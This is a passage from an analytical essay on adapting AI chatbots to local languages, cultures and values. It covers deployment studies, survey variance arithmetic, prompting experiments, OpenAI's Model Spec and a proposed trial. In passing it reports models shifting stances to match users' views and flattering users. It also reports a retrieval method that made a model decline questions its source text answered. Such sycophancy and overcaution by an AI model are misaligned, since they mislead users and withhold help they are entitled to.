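| ASHABot | Health | About 5,000 health workers | 2024 | India |
| ReadAI | Education | About 5,000 children | 2025 | Colombia, India |
| CataractBot | Health | About 2,000 patients | 2024 | India |
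| Shiksha Copilot | Education | About 1,100 teachers | 2024 | India |
| VetBot | Agriculture | Under 500 users | 2025 | India |
| LegalTranslateAI | Law | About 120,000 court judgments | 2019 | Bangladesh, India |

(ReadAI and LegalTranslateAI are pseudonyms.)

Dennison and colleagues identify six factors that shaped how these systems worked and who they reached:

- Language: developers had to adapt models to the way local people speak and write, often with data that communities had built.
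- Institution: the authority and support of organisations determined whether a system could grow beyond a pilot.
- Safety: human oversight and technical safeguards affected whether people trusted it.
- Task: some jobs need a fast reply, or speech instead of text, or have to work in difficult conditions.
- End-user demography: users differed in literacy, age, gender and cultural norms.
- Domain: each field has its own standard for a correct or trustworthy answer, so its experts had to stay involved.

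Values in the narrow sense appear mainly in the fifth factor, as one item among several. They may also affect the sixth, because experts who decide what counts as a good answer sometimes choose between priorities. But these teams would have needed to do most of the work they describe even if their users had shared all of the original model's values.

Institutions probably mattered so much because a large programme needs more than the few enthusiasts who can keep a pilot running. A hospital or health department can offer a chatbot to everyone it serves, train its staff and take responsibility for mistakes. It can also forbid its workers to use one. In six of the eight projects, a non-governmental organisation ran the programme and a technology company did the technical work. PROMPTS and FarmerChat, the two with the most users, had enough staff of their own to do both.

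One Laptop per Child, an older project, distributed cheap computers to schools in poor countries without that support. Dennison and colleagues cite research that found the laptops often went unused or became games machines, because teachers had no training, the curriculum had not changed, and some schools lacked electricity or internet access. Matching the laptops to local values would not have supplied the electricity or internet access.

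Supporters of localisation can reply that institutions are a source of shared values. A woman may trust a text message about her pregnancy because it comes from an organisation that has looked after her neighbours. But in that case a developer would gain users by finding the right partner, even without changing the model's priorities.

The study can't show how much each factor contributed, because it had no comparison group. Dennison and colleagues chose projects that already had active users, so they left out any that failed despite equally good translations or equally powerful partners. They interviewed people who had built or run the systems, not the users. Two of the four researchers had helped develop three of the projects. Neither was interviewed for the study, though, and a colleague with fewer ties to the participants conducted all the interviews.

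The user numbers don't measure trust or reliance either. PROMPTS handled about 1.1 million text messages a month, an average of roughly three for each of its 350,000 women, but a few women may have asked many questions while many others seldom wrote. This usage is also hard to compare with that of 1,100 teachers who might use a system to plan every lesson.

### Differences between countries

National figures on AI use are the least useful evidence for isolating the effect of values. In Tao and colleagues' tests, the values expressed by general models resembled those of English-speaking and Protestant European countries. If people in those countries used AI most, shared values could be one reason, but the countries also tend to be rich and well connected, and their languages are common in the data that models learn from. Even after adjusting for income and internet access, a researcher would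 have to separate the effect of values from that of language, which is difficult because the two often vary together.

Heim and colleagues cite an online depression course in the Netherlands that lost 17% of its Dutch users, while a version adapted for Turkish immigrants lost 42%. The adaptation did not necessarily cause the higher dropout, since the immigrants may have had less time, less privacy or less faith in online therapy to begin with. Comparisons between countries are even harder to interpret for the same reason.

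User counts for national models are just as ambiguous. A government that launches a model may also make it free, build it into public services and require schools to use it, and some governments block foreign competitors. Any of these could bring in millions of users who have no opinion about the model's values. Stronger evidence would be that people keep returning to a local model when they could use a foreign one at the same price, in the same language and with similar accuracy.

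## Whether developers can match the values of a local population

A developer who adapts a model to a country can at best match that country's average values. Most people's values differ from that average, so a model whose answers match a national survey perfectly can still give answers that the person using it disagrees with.

### The part of the distance that localisation removes

Suppose people's views on some question, such as how much say elders should have in a family decision, lie along a scale. Let m be the model's position, x the view of a randomly chosen user and μ the average view in her country. Let σ² be the variance within the country, meaning the average squared distance between its people and μ. Then:

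expected value of (m − x)² = (m − μ)² + σ²

The gap between the model and a user is the gap between the model and the average, plus the gap between the average and that user. Squaring that sum produces a term containing the product of the two gaps, but this term averages to zero across users because their deviations above and below the average cancel out.

Localisation moves m towards μ, so it can shrink only the first term. The variance within the country stays the same.

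Suppose the units are chosen so that the variance across everyone in every country is 1, and a tenth of it lies between countries. Then σ², the variance within a country, is 0.9. A model at the worldwide average is about 0.32 (the square root of 0.1) from a typical country's average, and 0.63 from the average of a country that is twice as unusual.

| Model's distance from the country's average | Expected squared distance from a user | After perfect localisation | Reduction |
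|---|---|---|---|
| 0.32 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 10% |
| 0.63 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 31% |

Even perfect localisation gives some people a worse match. If views within the country follow a bell curve, moving a model 0.32 to reach the national average brings it closer to about 57% of people and further from the other 43%. Moving it 0.63 brings it closer to about 63%. The majority grows when a developer corrects many values at once. With ten unrelated values, each off by 0.32, the correction brings the model closer overall to about 70% of people.

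### How much values differ between countries

A tenth is realistic for some values and too low for others. Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, analysed three sets of surveys, the largest covering almost 85,000 people in 62 countries. They found more agreement than disagreement between countries about which values matter most, and concluded that culture does not strongly determine values. People nearly everywhere gave high importance to values associated with autonomy, relatedness and competence. Only values about conformity seemed likely to be both shared within a culture and different between cultures.

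Newer work shows how much the answer depends on the topic. *Progressing Discourse From “How Much a Human’s Life is Cultural?”* (2025) used the World Values Survey (about 88,000 people in 59 countries) to calculate what share of the variance in people's answers lies between countries. By the formula, that share is also the reduction from perfect localisation for a model at a typical distance from a country. The last column gives the reduction for a model twice as far away.

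| Topic | Share of variance between countries | Reduction for a model twice the typical distance away |
|---|---|---|
| Science and technology | 9% | 28% |
| The economy | 13% | 37% |
| Migration | 17% | 45% |
| Religion | 26% | 58% |
| Sexuality | 31% | 64% |

A developer therefore has much more to gain from localising answers about sex or religion than answers about technology. But even on sexuality, differences between people in the same country account for more than two-thirds of the variance. The importance of family hardly varied between countries, although people who agree that family matters can disagree about whether the family should overrule a mother who wants a hospital birth.

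These shares are approximate. People misread questions or answer carelessly, which adds to the variance measured within a country, so the true differences between countries may be larger. But people in different countries may also use the same answer scale differently, which would make countries look further apart than they are. The ranking of topics also changed somewhat when the researchers added more Western countries.

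In *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026) examined how well a person's country predicts whether an AI model shares their values. They compared ten models with 50,116 respondents to the European Social Survey, which covers 29 European countries and Israel, and scored each person's match with each model from 0 to 1. Country explained about as much of the variation in these scores as 15 personal characteristics combined, including education, income, occupation and religion. The two together explained considerably more than either did alone.

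This gives some support to localisers. A person's country is very informative on its own, and differences in population makeup did not account for the gaps between countries. But a developer who looked only at country would miss that the models matched richer and better-educated people more closely.

The choice of model also made a large difference. On the questions that all ten models answered, average scores ranged from 0.58 for GPT-5.5 to 0.75 for Claude Opus 4.7. On a question with ten options, a score of 0.58 means missing a person's answer by about four options, and 0.75 means missing it by about two and a half. Switching models might therefore improve the match more than adapting one, though a model could also score well by choosing answers near the middle of the scale.

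### How far prompts can move a model

Cultural prompting is the easiest way to move a model towards a country's average values. *Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* found in 2023 that simple prompts could reproduce real cultural differences, but warned that a model's survey answers may not predict how it behaves in other uses.

Later results are uneven. Luther and Brown (2025), in *The American Ghost in the Machine*, tested eight models with a 24-question survey based on the work of Geert Hofstede. Hofstede compared national cultures on six dimensions, such as individualism and acceptance of unequal power. Luther and Brown gave each model the survey 50 times without naming a country and 50 times for each of six named countries. They added up the gaps between the model's six scores and the country's.

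When no country was named, five of the eight models came closest to the United States. Naming a country reduced the total distance across the six countries for seven models. DeepSeek-V3.1's total fell by about 24%, from 1,037 points to 792. Llama 3.1 was the exception and moved away from the named country in five of the six cases.

| Country named in the prompt | Change in the eight models' combined distance from it |
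|---|---|
| India | −22% |
| Japan | −19% |
| China | −17% |
| United States | −13% |
| Iran | +4% |
| France | +14% |

Japan and China had started out furthest from the models, so the models remained far from both. None met the researchers' standard for a strong match with China, which was to come within an average of 15 points per dimension, even though two of the models were from the Chinese company DeepSeek. When the prompt named France, every model was closer to the United States than to France. Mistral Large, from a French company, was 212 points from France and 132 from the United States.

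Some of the errors look like stereotypes. Models answering as Japanese people gave surprisingly strict answers about company rules and gave free time less importance than real Japanese respondents did. Models answering as Indian or Chinese people expressed the most national pride, which moved their scores away from the survey results.

This kind of exaggeration can cancel the benefit of localisation. If a model starts 0.32 to one side of a country's average and a prompt moves it 0.64 towards the other side, it ends up 0.32 past the average, and its expected squared distance from a user is still 1.0.

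Veselovsky, Argin and colleagues (2025), in *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, found a similar trade-off. Naming a culture in the prompt made answers more local, but also less varied and more stereotyped. When the researchers instead adjusted the model's internal calculations directly, a method called steering, the answers were local but kept their variety and were less stereotyped.

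Variety doesn't bring a model closer to the person asking for advice, though it is useful if someone wants ten ideas for a story set in Lagos. If the variance within a country is 0.9, a model that answered each time like a randomly chosen person from the user's country would reflect the country's diversity perfectly, but its expected squared distance from the user would be 1.8. For a model that always gave the average answer, that distance would be 0.9.

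A model may not adapt to local values just because people write to it in their own language. *LLMs and Cultural Values* (Rigouts Terryn and Bulté, 2026) put 63 survey questions to ten models in 11 languages. Naming the culture in the prompt improved the match more than using its language did, and doing both was no better than naming the culture in English. Whatever the prompt, the models' answers still leaned towards the values of the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan.

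A smaller study, *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (Luther and Brown, 2025), found much the same when it compared six models with China. The models' combined distance from China was 1,350 points in English and 1,145 in Chinese. Naming China in the prompt reduced it to 948 in English but only to 1,059 in Chinese. A Chinese user who writes in Chinese without naming China would therefore get only part of the available improvement.

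The studies' results for Japan conflict. Rigouts Terryn and Bulté list it among the countries that models favour, while *The American Ghost in the Machine* found it was one of the two countries furthest from the models' default answers. They used different models and different sets of questions, so a developer could reach opposite conclusions about how well a model suits Japan depending on the test.

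*Prompt and Prejudice* (2026), a Princeton thesis that tested eight models on eight countries, found that a prompt could bring a model closer to a country's values overall without moving it in the right direction. For example, a model whose answers are too secular for a country might become less individualistic instead of more religious, and still end up closer overall. The thesis also found that names influenced the models' answers but were a less reliable cue than stating the country, so a model that infers a user's culture from her name will often be wrong.

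### When people meet a model's version of their culture

A model's match with survey answers also doesn't show whether people recognise their culture when they talk to it. In *AI as a deliberative partner fosters intercultural empathy for Americans* (Villanueva, Bobinac and colleagues, 2025), 316 Americans and 289 people from Brazil, Colombia, Mexico and Nicaragua discussed issues such as abortion or genetically modified crops with a Llama chatbot, in English, Spanish or Portuguese.

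The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three chatbots. One presented the range of views held in the participant's country, another presented the range held in a different country, and the third stubbornly defended one side. Participants rated the replies with emojis during the conversation and answered questions about intercultural empathy before and after it.

Americans who talked to the chatbot that represented a different country enjoyed the conversation more and were more satisfied with it, and both reactions were associated with greater empathy. The researchers found no such effect among Latin Americans. But they did not report a direct effect of the chatbot on empathy even for Americans, and they could not randomise enjoyment, so people who were already becoming more open to other cultures may have enjoyed the conversation more for that reason. The estimated effects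 through enjoyment (0.038 for Americans and 0.013 for Latin Americans) are also too uncertain to establish a difference between the groups. The contrast was clearer for satisfaction (0.053 and −0.001).

The feedback suggests why the chatbot did worse with Latin Americans. They labelled it "culturally unknowledgeable" more often than Americans did, and were more likely to call it disrespectful whichever version they used. A Brazilian compared a reply about modified crops to an essay for the national school exam. A Colombian wanted more about farmers' incomes and access to foreign markets, which seems to be a complaint about local knowledge and detail rather than values.

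Villanueva and colleagues blame Llama 3's training data, only about 5% of which was in languages other than English. That is plausible, but they didn't compare Llama with a model trained on more Spanish and Portuguese. The experiment shows that a chatbot can write in someone's language, with instructions to represent her country, and still not seem to know the place. It doesn't show that matching would have raised empathy, because the Americans gained empathy from a chatbot that represented a country other than their own.

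Knowing a community's way of speaking can also backfire. *Not Like Us, Hunty* (Basoah, Chechelnitsky and colleagues, 2025) studied 498 speakers of African American English and 487 speakers of queer slang, all in the United States. Participants watched two short videos and answered hard questions about details, such as the colour of a woman's watch. An AI offered help in standard American English for one video and in the participant's own dialect for the other. Participants chose whether to use its answer or work out their own. They never saw the AI's answers, so they could judge it only by its way of speaking.

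The table shows the results for the roughly 800 people who recognised the dialect, with the size of each difference as Cohen's d.

| | African American English speakers | Queer slang speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Reliance | Higher with standard English (0.12) | No clear difference |
| Stated trust | Higher with standard English (0.19) | No clear difference |
| Frustration | Lower with standard English (0.21) | Lower with standard English (0.25) |
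| Sense of connection with the AI | No clear difference | Higher with slang (0.23) |
| Overall preference | Standard English (0.44) | No clear difference |

The differences in reliance and trust are small, but they contradict the researchers' prediction that people would trust and rely on an AI more if it spoke like them. Reactions also varied within each group. One person enjoyed being called "diva", while another thought the slang mocked LGBTQ+ people. Some speakers of African American English found the AI relatable, and others said it sounded like a joke.

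GPT-4 had written the dialect phrases, and reviewers checked only that they could identify the dialect. Participants might have responded better to a more accurate imitation. But one participant objected to an AI using African American English at all if the person programming it wasn't Black, and more accurate grammar would not answer that objection. Black women in the breast-screening project similarly rejected a chatbot with a Sotho name. Dialect is part of how a system speaks, not what it values, so the experiment can't show how these people would have reacted to an AI that shared their priorities.

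### What people want an AI to be like

People in different cultures may also want different things from AI, apart from any values it expresses. Ge, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *How Culture Shapes What People Want From AI*, asked 127 European Americans, 105 African Americans and 116 Chinese people to imagine a future AI, such as one that manages a home or helps with learning.

| | European Americans | African Americans | Chinese |
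|---|---|---|---|
| Importance of having control over the AI (1 to 5) | 4.21 | 4.08 | 3.72 |
| Importance of feeling connected to it (1 to 5) | 2.61 | 3.13 | 3.81 |
| Would prefer an AI with feelings and emotions | 24% | 44% | 82% |
| Would prefer an AI with autonomy | 28% | 48% | 76% |
| Would prefer an AI that also needs care from people | 17% | 31% | 59% |

Cultural group accounted for 5% of the variance in the importance of control, 17% for connection, and 33% for how active and lifelike people wanted the AI to be. The last share is as large as the one the World Values Survey shows for sexuality. However, Ge and colleagues chose these three groups because earlier research suggested they would differ, so a random set of countries would probably show smaller shares.

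Suppose a developer could set how much connection an AI offers on the same five-point scale. Under the variance formula, an AI set to the Chinese average would have an expected squared distance of 2.79 from what a European American wants. Resetting it to the European American average would cut that by about half, to 1.35. For control, the same adjustment would cut the expected squared distance by only about 22%.

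A developer might therefore gain more by changing how sociable a system is than by changing its opinions. But the participants were describing imaginary products, and Ge and colleagues don't know whether these preferences predict how people behave with real ones. The three groups also differed in age, sex and income, although the cultural differences remained after the researchers adjusted for these.

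### Matching the person instead

A model can reduce the second term of the formula only by learning about the individual user. The robot in Bhat and colleagues' game did this when it estimated, from each player's choices, how much that player cared about their health.

Even a little information about a person can bring a model closer to her view than perfect localisation alone. Suppose a user makes one remark that reveals her view with some error, and the variance of that error is 0.9, the same as the variance of views within her country. The best estimate of her view is then halfway between her remark and the national average, and its expected squared distance from her view is 0.45. For a perfectly localised model without the remark, that figure would be 0.9.

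The remark also reduces localisation's advantage from 0.10 to about 0.03. If the developer had started from an unlocalised model 0.32 away from the national average, the result after the remark would be about 0.48 instead of 0.45. The advantage would keep shrinking as the user said more, so the national average is most useful in a first conversation or in a system that keeps no record of its users.

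Matching an AI to each person's views has drawbacks that matching it to a local population avoids. The system can easily become sycophantic, and it is harder for outsiders to check.

Matching values closely would also require collecting sensitive information. Localisation could help most with questions about religion and sexuality, but people in the same country disagree widely about these, so the system would need to know what each user believes. A gay user in a country that punishes homosexuality has good reason not to want a company or a ministry to hold that information.

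Finally, the advice sometimes affects someone other than the user. If a health worker asks a chatbot about a family that resists a hospital birth, the chatbot could match the health worker's values perfectly and still be far from the mother's.

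## What this means for deciding when to localise

Localising a system can bring in more users and also lead them to follow more of its mistakes. Whether localising is worthwhile depends on how often the system is wrong and how much harm its mistakes do. A developer can estimate this before building anything.

### A break-even example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a neutral version of a system gets 90% of its answers right, and users follow 80% of the right answers and 55% of the wrong ones. A localised version is just as accurate but receives 20% more questions, and users follow 90% of its right answers and 85% of its wrong ones.

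Count the benefit of following a right answer as 1, the harm of following a wrong one as h, and the value of ignoring an answer as 0. For each question that the neutral version would receive, the two versions are worth:

neutral = 0.9 × 0.80 − 0.1 × 0.55 × h = 0.72 − 0.055h

localised = 1.2 × (0.9 × 0.90 − 0.1 × 0.85 × h) = 0.972 − 0.102h

The localised version is worse once h exceeds about 5.4.

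| Harm of following a wrong answer (h) | Neutral version | Localised version |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.87 |
| 5.4 | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| 10 | 0.17 | −0.05 |
| 20 | −0.38 | −1.07 |

A bad recipe usually does little harm beyond wasted ingredients and a disappointing dinner, so h is probably near 1 and the developer should localise. A wrong drug dose can do far more harm than a right one does good. If h is 20, the neutral version is better than the localised one, but both are worse than having no system. The developer should then make the system more accurate before deciding whether to localise it.

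The harm a wrong answer can do depends on the specific question as well as the subject. For example, a wrong recipe for a child with a peanut allergy can cause serious harm, as a wrong drug dose can.

Accuracy changes the answer a great deal. If a is the share of answers that are right and users behave as before, the break-even point is:

h = 0.6 × a/(1 − a)

| Accuracy | Localised version is worse when h exceeds |
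|---|---|
| 80% | 2.4 |
| 90% | 5.4 |
| 95% | 11 |
| 99% | 59 |

With h at 20, the localised version becomes the better choice at an accuracy of about 97%.

The extra questions that localisation brings in also affect the break-even point, and their value is easy to overestimate. Without them, the break-even point at 90% accuracy would fall from 5.4 to 3. The example also assumes that these questions would otherwise have gone unanswered. If people would instead have asked a nurse who is always right, and followed the nurse's advice 80% of the time, the break-even point would fall to about 2, because the chatbot would be drawing people away from a better source of advice.

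Choosing h requires a value judgement. A clinician could estimate how many mothers a wrong answer would injure, but not how a family weighs an injury against a needless trip to hospital. Local people's values may be more useful for deciding how cautious a system should be than for wording its answers.

### Four ways to localise

The four main options change different parts of this calculation.

| Option | What it is most likely to change | Main danger |
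|---|---|---|
| Language and local facts only | Use and accuracy | Lower accuracy in languages with little training data |
| Manner but not substance | Use and willingness to follow advice | More wrong advice followed |
| Answers to contested moral questions | Which option the system recommends | Imposing the majority's or the government's view |
| Letting users choose | How well the system matches each person | People choose a system that agrees with them |

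Adapting language and local facts is the safest first step because it can both add users and remove mistakes. Suppose it brings the same 20% increase in questions and raises accuracy from 90% to 93%, while users follow right and wrong answers as readily as they did with the neutral version. Its value is then 0.893 − 0.046h, which is higher than the neutral version's at any level of harm, h. It is also higher than that of the localised version in the first example once h exceeds about 1.4.

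That depends on the system working well in the new language. If accuracy fell to 85% instead, the adapted version would be worse than the neutral one once h exceeded about 2.2. (For people who can't read the original language, the real alternative may be no system at all.)

Arafa (2026), in *Talking your language*, describes a recent system of this kind, Jais 3, from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence and the Abu Dhabi company Inception42. The Jais platform can transcribe Modern Standard Arabic and dialects from 19 Arab countries. People in those countries disagree about many things, but a system can handle their speech without settling whose values to follow. OpenAI also started with local content in its pilot of ChatGPT for students in Estonia, adapting it to the national curriculum and local approaches to teaching.

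Changing only the manner still carries some risk, because a friendlier voice can make people less careful with the same facts, as the Rajasthan study suggests. A developer should therefore test a new persona on wrong answers as well as right ones. The test hardly matters for a recipe assistant, but a health chatbot persona that users love is a safety problem if it leads them to follow twice as much wrong advice, even if every sentence it was given to deliver is unchanged.

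The break-even calculation doesn't work for contested moral questions, because people disagree about which answers are wrong. Here the case for localising rests mainly on fairness and self-government, so the developer needs to ask who chose the priorities and whether people who disagree can change them. A more cautious approach is to describe local views without adopting them. A chatbot asked about the family that resists a hospital birth could explain that many families nearby leave such decisions to elders. It could also explain the law on the mother's consent and how dangerous a home birth would be for her. Its account of the danger should be the same in every localised version.

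Letting users choose between versions of a model can match their views better than localisation does, at least on a single issue. In the earlier example, perfect localisation left an expected squared distance of 0.9 between the model and a user. A developer could instead offer two versions, placed as well as possible on either side of the average. If views follow a bell curve and everyone picks the nearer version, the expected squared distance falls to about 0.33. With three versions, it falls to about 0.17.

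The benefit shrinks quickly when people disagree about many unrelated things. With ten such issues of equal importance, two versions would reduce the total distance by only about 6%, because they can differ usefully along just one line of disagreement. Letting people choose also doesn't stop them from picking a version that flatters them. One compromise is to let users choose the language, tone and moral perspective, but give everyone the same facts and warnings.

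### What OpenAI allows

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, contains unusually specific rules on localisation. The October 2025 version gives each rule one of five levels of authority. Guidelines are the weakest, and hints in the context can override them. For example, a request to talk like a realistic pirate overrides the guideline against swearing. User-level rules are stronger, and only an explicit instruction from a user or developer, or a higher-level rule, can override them.

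In ChatGPT and OpenAI's other consumer products, localisation may override only guidelines, except where the law requires more. The rule that models should take an objective point of view is at the user level, so localisation can't override it. On moral questions such as whether euthanasia should be legal, it requires models to give the relevant laws, social norms and cultural perspectives without taking a stance. The exception is violations of fundamental human rights, such as slavery, which models should clearly call wrong.

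Users have weaker protection against a model staying silent on a topic. The rule that no topic is off limits is only a guideline, so the limit on localisation does not cover it, although a separate rule forbids models from steering users by refusing to discuss controversial topics. Where the law requires ChatGPT to leave something out, OpenAI promises to tell the user in each answer what type of information is missing and why, and to identify anything added. A user who sees such a notice knows to look elsewhere, even if the answer would otherwise have seemed complete.

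OpenAI encourages companies that build their own products on its models to follow these limits but does not require them to. In one of the Model Spec's examples, a developer tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action, and the model tells a user that affirmative action is wrong. OpenAI considers this correct behaviour, though it acknowledges that the user may not know about the instruction. A health ministry that builds a chatbot on an OpenAI model could therefore give it the ministry's moral views without telling anyone. OpenAI's bans on uses such as persecution, mass surveillance and large-scale manipulation would still apply.

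In February, Albergotti (2026) reported in *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi's G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* that OpenAI and the Emirati company G42 were building a version of ChatGPT for the government of the United Arab Emirates (UAE). For such projects, OpenAI adjusts an existing model instead of training a new one. This version was to be fluent in the local dialect and might restrict some content. One person who worked on it said the UAE hoped it would follow the monarchy's political line.

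OpenAI published its localisation policy on the same day. If the government version isn't a direct-to-consumer product, the policy's promise not to change the balance of facts would not cover it. According to Albergotti, people in the UAE will still be able to use the global ChatGPT, subject to Emirati law, so they could compare the two versions. OpenAI's work in the country has continued to grow, and in November The National's *Abu Dhabi agrees OpenAI deals to transform government services and education* (2026) reported a series of new agreements.

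OpenAI revised the Model Spec on October 29, 2026, and organised it around five values, including faithfulness to human intent, honesty and human agency (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). Mowshowitz (2026) compared the two versions in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* and found that the "red-line" principles, which contain the limit on localisation, had not changed.

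Three other changes matter for localisation. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that models should still be objective by default, and that users and developers can explicitly ask for a particular perspective. But a model should not infer that someone wants one merely from what it thinks they would like to hear. This appears to rule out what GPT-5.5 did in Timoneda's audit, when its position on abortion shifted with the views that users revealed. It also favours letting people choose a perspective over guessing it from their name or language. (OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the Model Spec.)

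Under the revised version, models should also follow relevant social norms, which gives local customs a clearer role. This alone doesn't settle hard cases such as the hospital birth, where the family's custom and the health worker's professional duty are both relevant norms but conflict with each other.

Finally, OpenAI dropped most of its detailed guidance on style so that style can adapt to what people prefer. Its rules protect the content of an answer much better than the user's judgement of it. Adapting style to preference is reasonable for most conversations but riskier for health advice, as the Rajasthan workers' preference for Radhika showed.

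A published rule is still more useful than none, because outsiders can test whether a model follows it. In March, OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) added a pledge that OpenAI would never deliberately use its own standing instructions to compromise ChatGPT's objectivity. If OpenAI changed ChatGPT's politics the way xAI changed Grok's, it would break a public promise.

### Keeping trust appropriate

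A developer could give a system a familiar local voice for routine questions and a plain or official one for questions where a mistake would be dangerous.

In the break-even example, suppose that 70% of questions have an h of 1 and the other 30% have an h of 10. If each kind of question brings in users as before, the average values are:

| Voice | Value per question |
|---|---|
| Neutral for everything | 0.52 |
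| Local for everything | 0.59 |
| Local for low-stakes questions, neutral for high-stakes ones | 0.66 |

The last figure assumes that the local voice attracts no extra high-stakes questions once the system switches to the plain voice. If people who came for the local voice stayed after the switch, the figure would be 0.67. An official voice could increase the gain if it made people better at spotting mistakes, as it seemed to do in Rajasthan.

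Switching between voices only works if the system detects that a question is high-stakes. "How much of this syrup should I give him?" could come from someone making pancakes or from a parent with a sick baby. Users may also come to assume that answers in the friendly voice are safe, which would make it more harmful for the system to miss a danger. A developer would need to test the switching as well as each voice.

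Another approach is for a system to state its uncertainty. *I Don't Know* (Di Scala, de Boer and Yolum, 2026) presents CERTA, a method for retrieval-augmented generation, in which a system looks up a text and answers from it. Many health chatbots use this technique to keep their answers close to approved guidance. Its usual weakness is that the system may answer just as confidently when the text it finds is irrelevant.

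CERTA uses three scores: how similar the question is to the text, the text to the answer, and the answer to the question. To calculate them, the researchers turned each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and measured how close the lists were. They compared four set-ups:

- Plain retrieval: the model answers the question from the text.
- CERTA-0: the prompt also asks the model to be honest about how certain it is.
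- CERTA-1: the prompt adds the similarity between the question and the text, and explains that a low score means low certainty.
- CERTA-2: the model answers once, receives scores based on all three similarities, and answers again.

They tested these with GPT-4.1 and Mistral Small 3.1 on 30 multiple-choice questions about facts, personal preferences, moral choices and opinions the user had already stated. Each question came with three texts: one with the answer, one with only part of it and one about something else. Every question included "I don't know" as a choice.

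| Set-up | "I don't know" answers, of 180 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Plain retrieval | 106 | 59% |
| CERTA-0 | 124 | 69% |
| CERTA-1 | 149 | 83% |
| CERTA-2 | 142 | 79% |

(The paper gives the total as 240 per set-up, but 90 pairs of questions and texts with two models make 180, which also fits its overall total of 720.)

Simply asking for honesty produced 18 of the 43 extra "I don't know" answers that CERTA-1 gave. The more complicated CERTA-2 did no better than CERTA-1. One reason may be that averaging the scores can hide a serious problem. In one case the text was almost unrelated to the question (similarity 0.19), but the average was 0.47 because the answer resembled both. These scores measure resemblance, so a system shouldn't present 0.47 to users as a 47% chance of being right.

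An AI can be too cautious. When the text contained the answer, GPT-4.1 gave a definite answer to 22 of the 30 questions with plain retrieval, but to only 12 with CERTA-1. Eight of the questions were about personal taste or had no known answer, so at most 22 could reasonably have had a definite answer. Di Scala and colleagues consider the extra caution appropriate, particularly on moral questions, but a health worker who keeps getting "I don't know" in reply to questions the manual answers will soon stop asking.

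The test also could show little about whether CERTA reduces sycophancy, because no set-up agreed with both users when two users held opposite views. Di Scala and colleagues did not test the system with users, so the experiment shows that CERTA can make a model more hesitant, but not that this hesitation leads people to trust the model appropriately.

Having the AI say "I don't know" could still help considerably, and unlike a warning, it doesn't depend on the user noticing the mistake. If both versions in the break-even example gave that reply in place of 40% of their wrong answers and 10% of their right ones, the localised version would remain the better choice until h reached about 8, instead of 5.4.

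### A trial that separates values from language and persona

A developer could replace the invented numbers with real ones by running a trial. It would need participants who read two languages well, so that the language could vary without making the advice unintelligible. Health workers who speak a regional language at home and trained in the national one would do. Researchers would randomly give each person one of 12 versions of a chatbot, made by combining three features:

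| Feature | Versions |
|---|---|
| Values | Local priorities, clearly different priorities, or a balanced answer that takes no side |
| Persona | A plain robot or a local colleague |
| Language | The regional language or the national one |

The values would affect only the answers to contested questions. Answers to factual questions would be the same in all 12 versions, apart from the translation and the persona's greeting. If people given local priorities then followed more wrong advice about vaccination dates, this would show that trust had spread from questions where shared values are relevant to questions where they aren't. The balanced version would show whether people are drawn to a system that shares their values or put off by one that doesn't.

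Before the trial, the researchers should survey the community on the contested cases to learn local priorities. They should also record each participant's own answers, because some may disagree with their neighbours. Afterwards, they should ask participants which values the chatbot's answers seemed to reflect. If people can't tell the three sets of values apart, a finding of no effect would be very weak evidence that matching values makes no difference.

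Nobody should plant errors in a chatbot that people are using to treat patients, so participants could work through invented cases once a month in a practice mode that looks like the real chatbot. They would know that it contains some deliberate mistakes. At the end of each session, before anyone goes back to work, the researchers would correct every mistake and check that participants had understood the corrections. They should use only questions whose answers local clinicians agree on. In the live chatbot, clinicians could review a random sample of answers and correct any dangerous ones at once.

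These sessions would make participants somewhat more alert than usual, so the trial would probably underestimate how much wrong advice people follow in ordinary use. Comparisons between versions should be less biased, since everyone would get the same warning.

The number of participants depends on the smallest difference worth finding. To detect a rise in the share of wrong advice followed from p₁ to p₂, with an 80% chance of success and the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about this many independent decisions:

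n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)]/(p₂ − p₁)²

For a rise from 50% to 60%, that is 7.85 × 0.49/0.01, or about 385. The Rajasthan study was far too small to detect a difference of this size.

One person's decisions are not independent, because some people follow nearly every answer and others are suspicious of them all. If each person judges m wrong answers and ρ is the correlation between two decisions by the same person, the researchers must multiply the number of decisions by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With ten wrong answers each and a correlation of 0.2, they need 385 × 2.8 = 1,078 decisions, or 108 people per group. Showing each person 20 wrong answers would only reduce the group to 93 people, so it is better to recruit more people than to ask each one more questions. If colleagues at the same clinic are likely to compare chatbots, the researchers should assign whole clinics to a version, which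 requires even more people.

A group here means everyone who gets the same setting of one feature, not everyone who gets one of the 12 versions. The same participants can therefore be used to compare values, persona and language. Testing whether local values matter more when a local persona expresses them requires about four times as many people to detect a difference of the same size.

Researchers also need to include right advice in the practice sessions, to see whether people have become worse at judging advice or just more willing to agree. Suppose both groups follow 80% of right advice, but one follows 50% of wrong advice and the other follows 60%. The second group's calibration score is then 0.10 lower, and detecting that difference takes about 636 independent decisions on right advice and 636 on wrong advice in each group.

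Measuring continued use takes the most participants, because each person gives only a yes-or-no result. The researchers could record whether each participant asks the chatbot a real question in the sixth month, without payment or a reminder, and count everyone who was offered it, including those who never opened it. Every participant should also have free access to a general chatbot, so that staying with the assigned one is a choice. To detect a rise in continued use from 30% to 40%, the trial would need about 354 people for each of the three sets of values, or roughly 1,060 in total. A developer who can't afford that could run only the practice sessions, with about a third as many people. This would show whether local values make the chatbot's mistakes more persuasive, but not whether they keep people using it.
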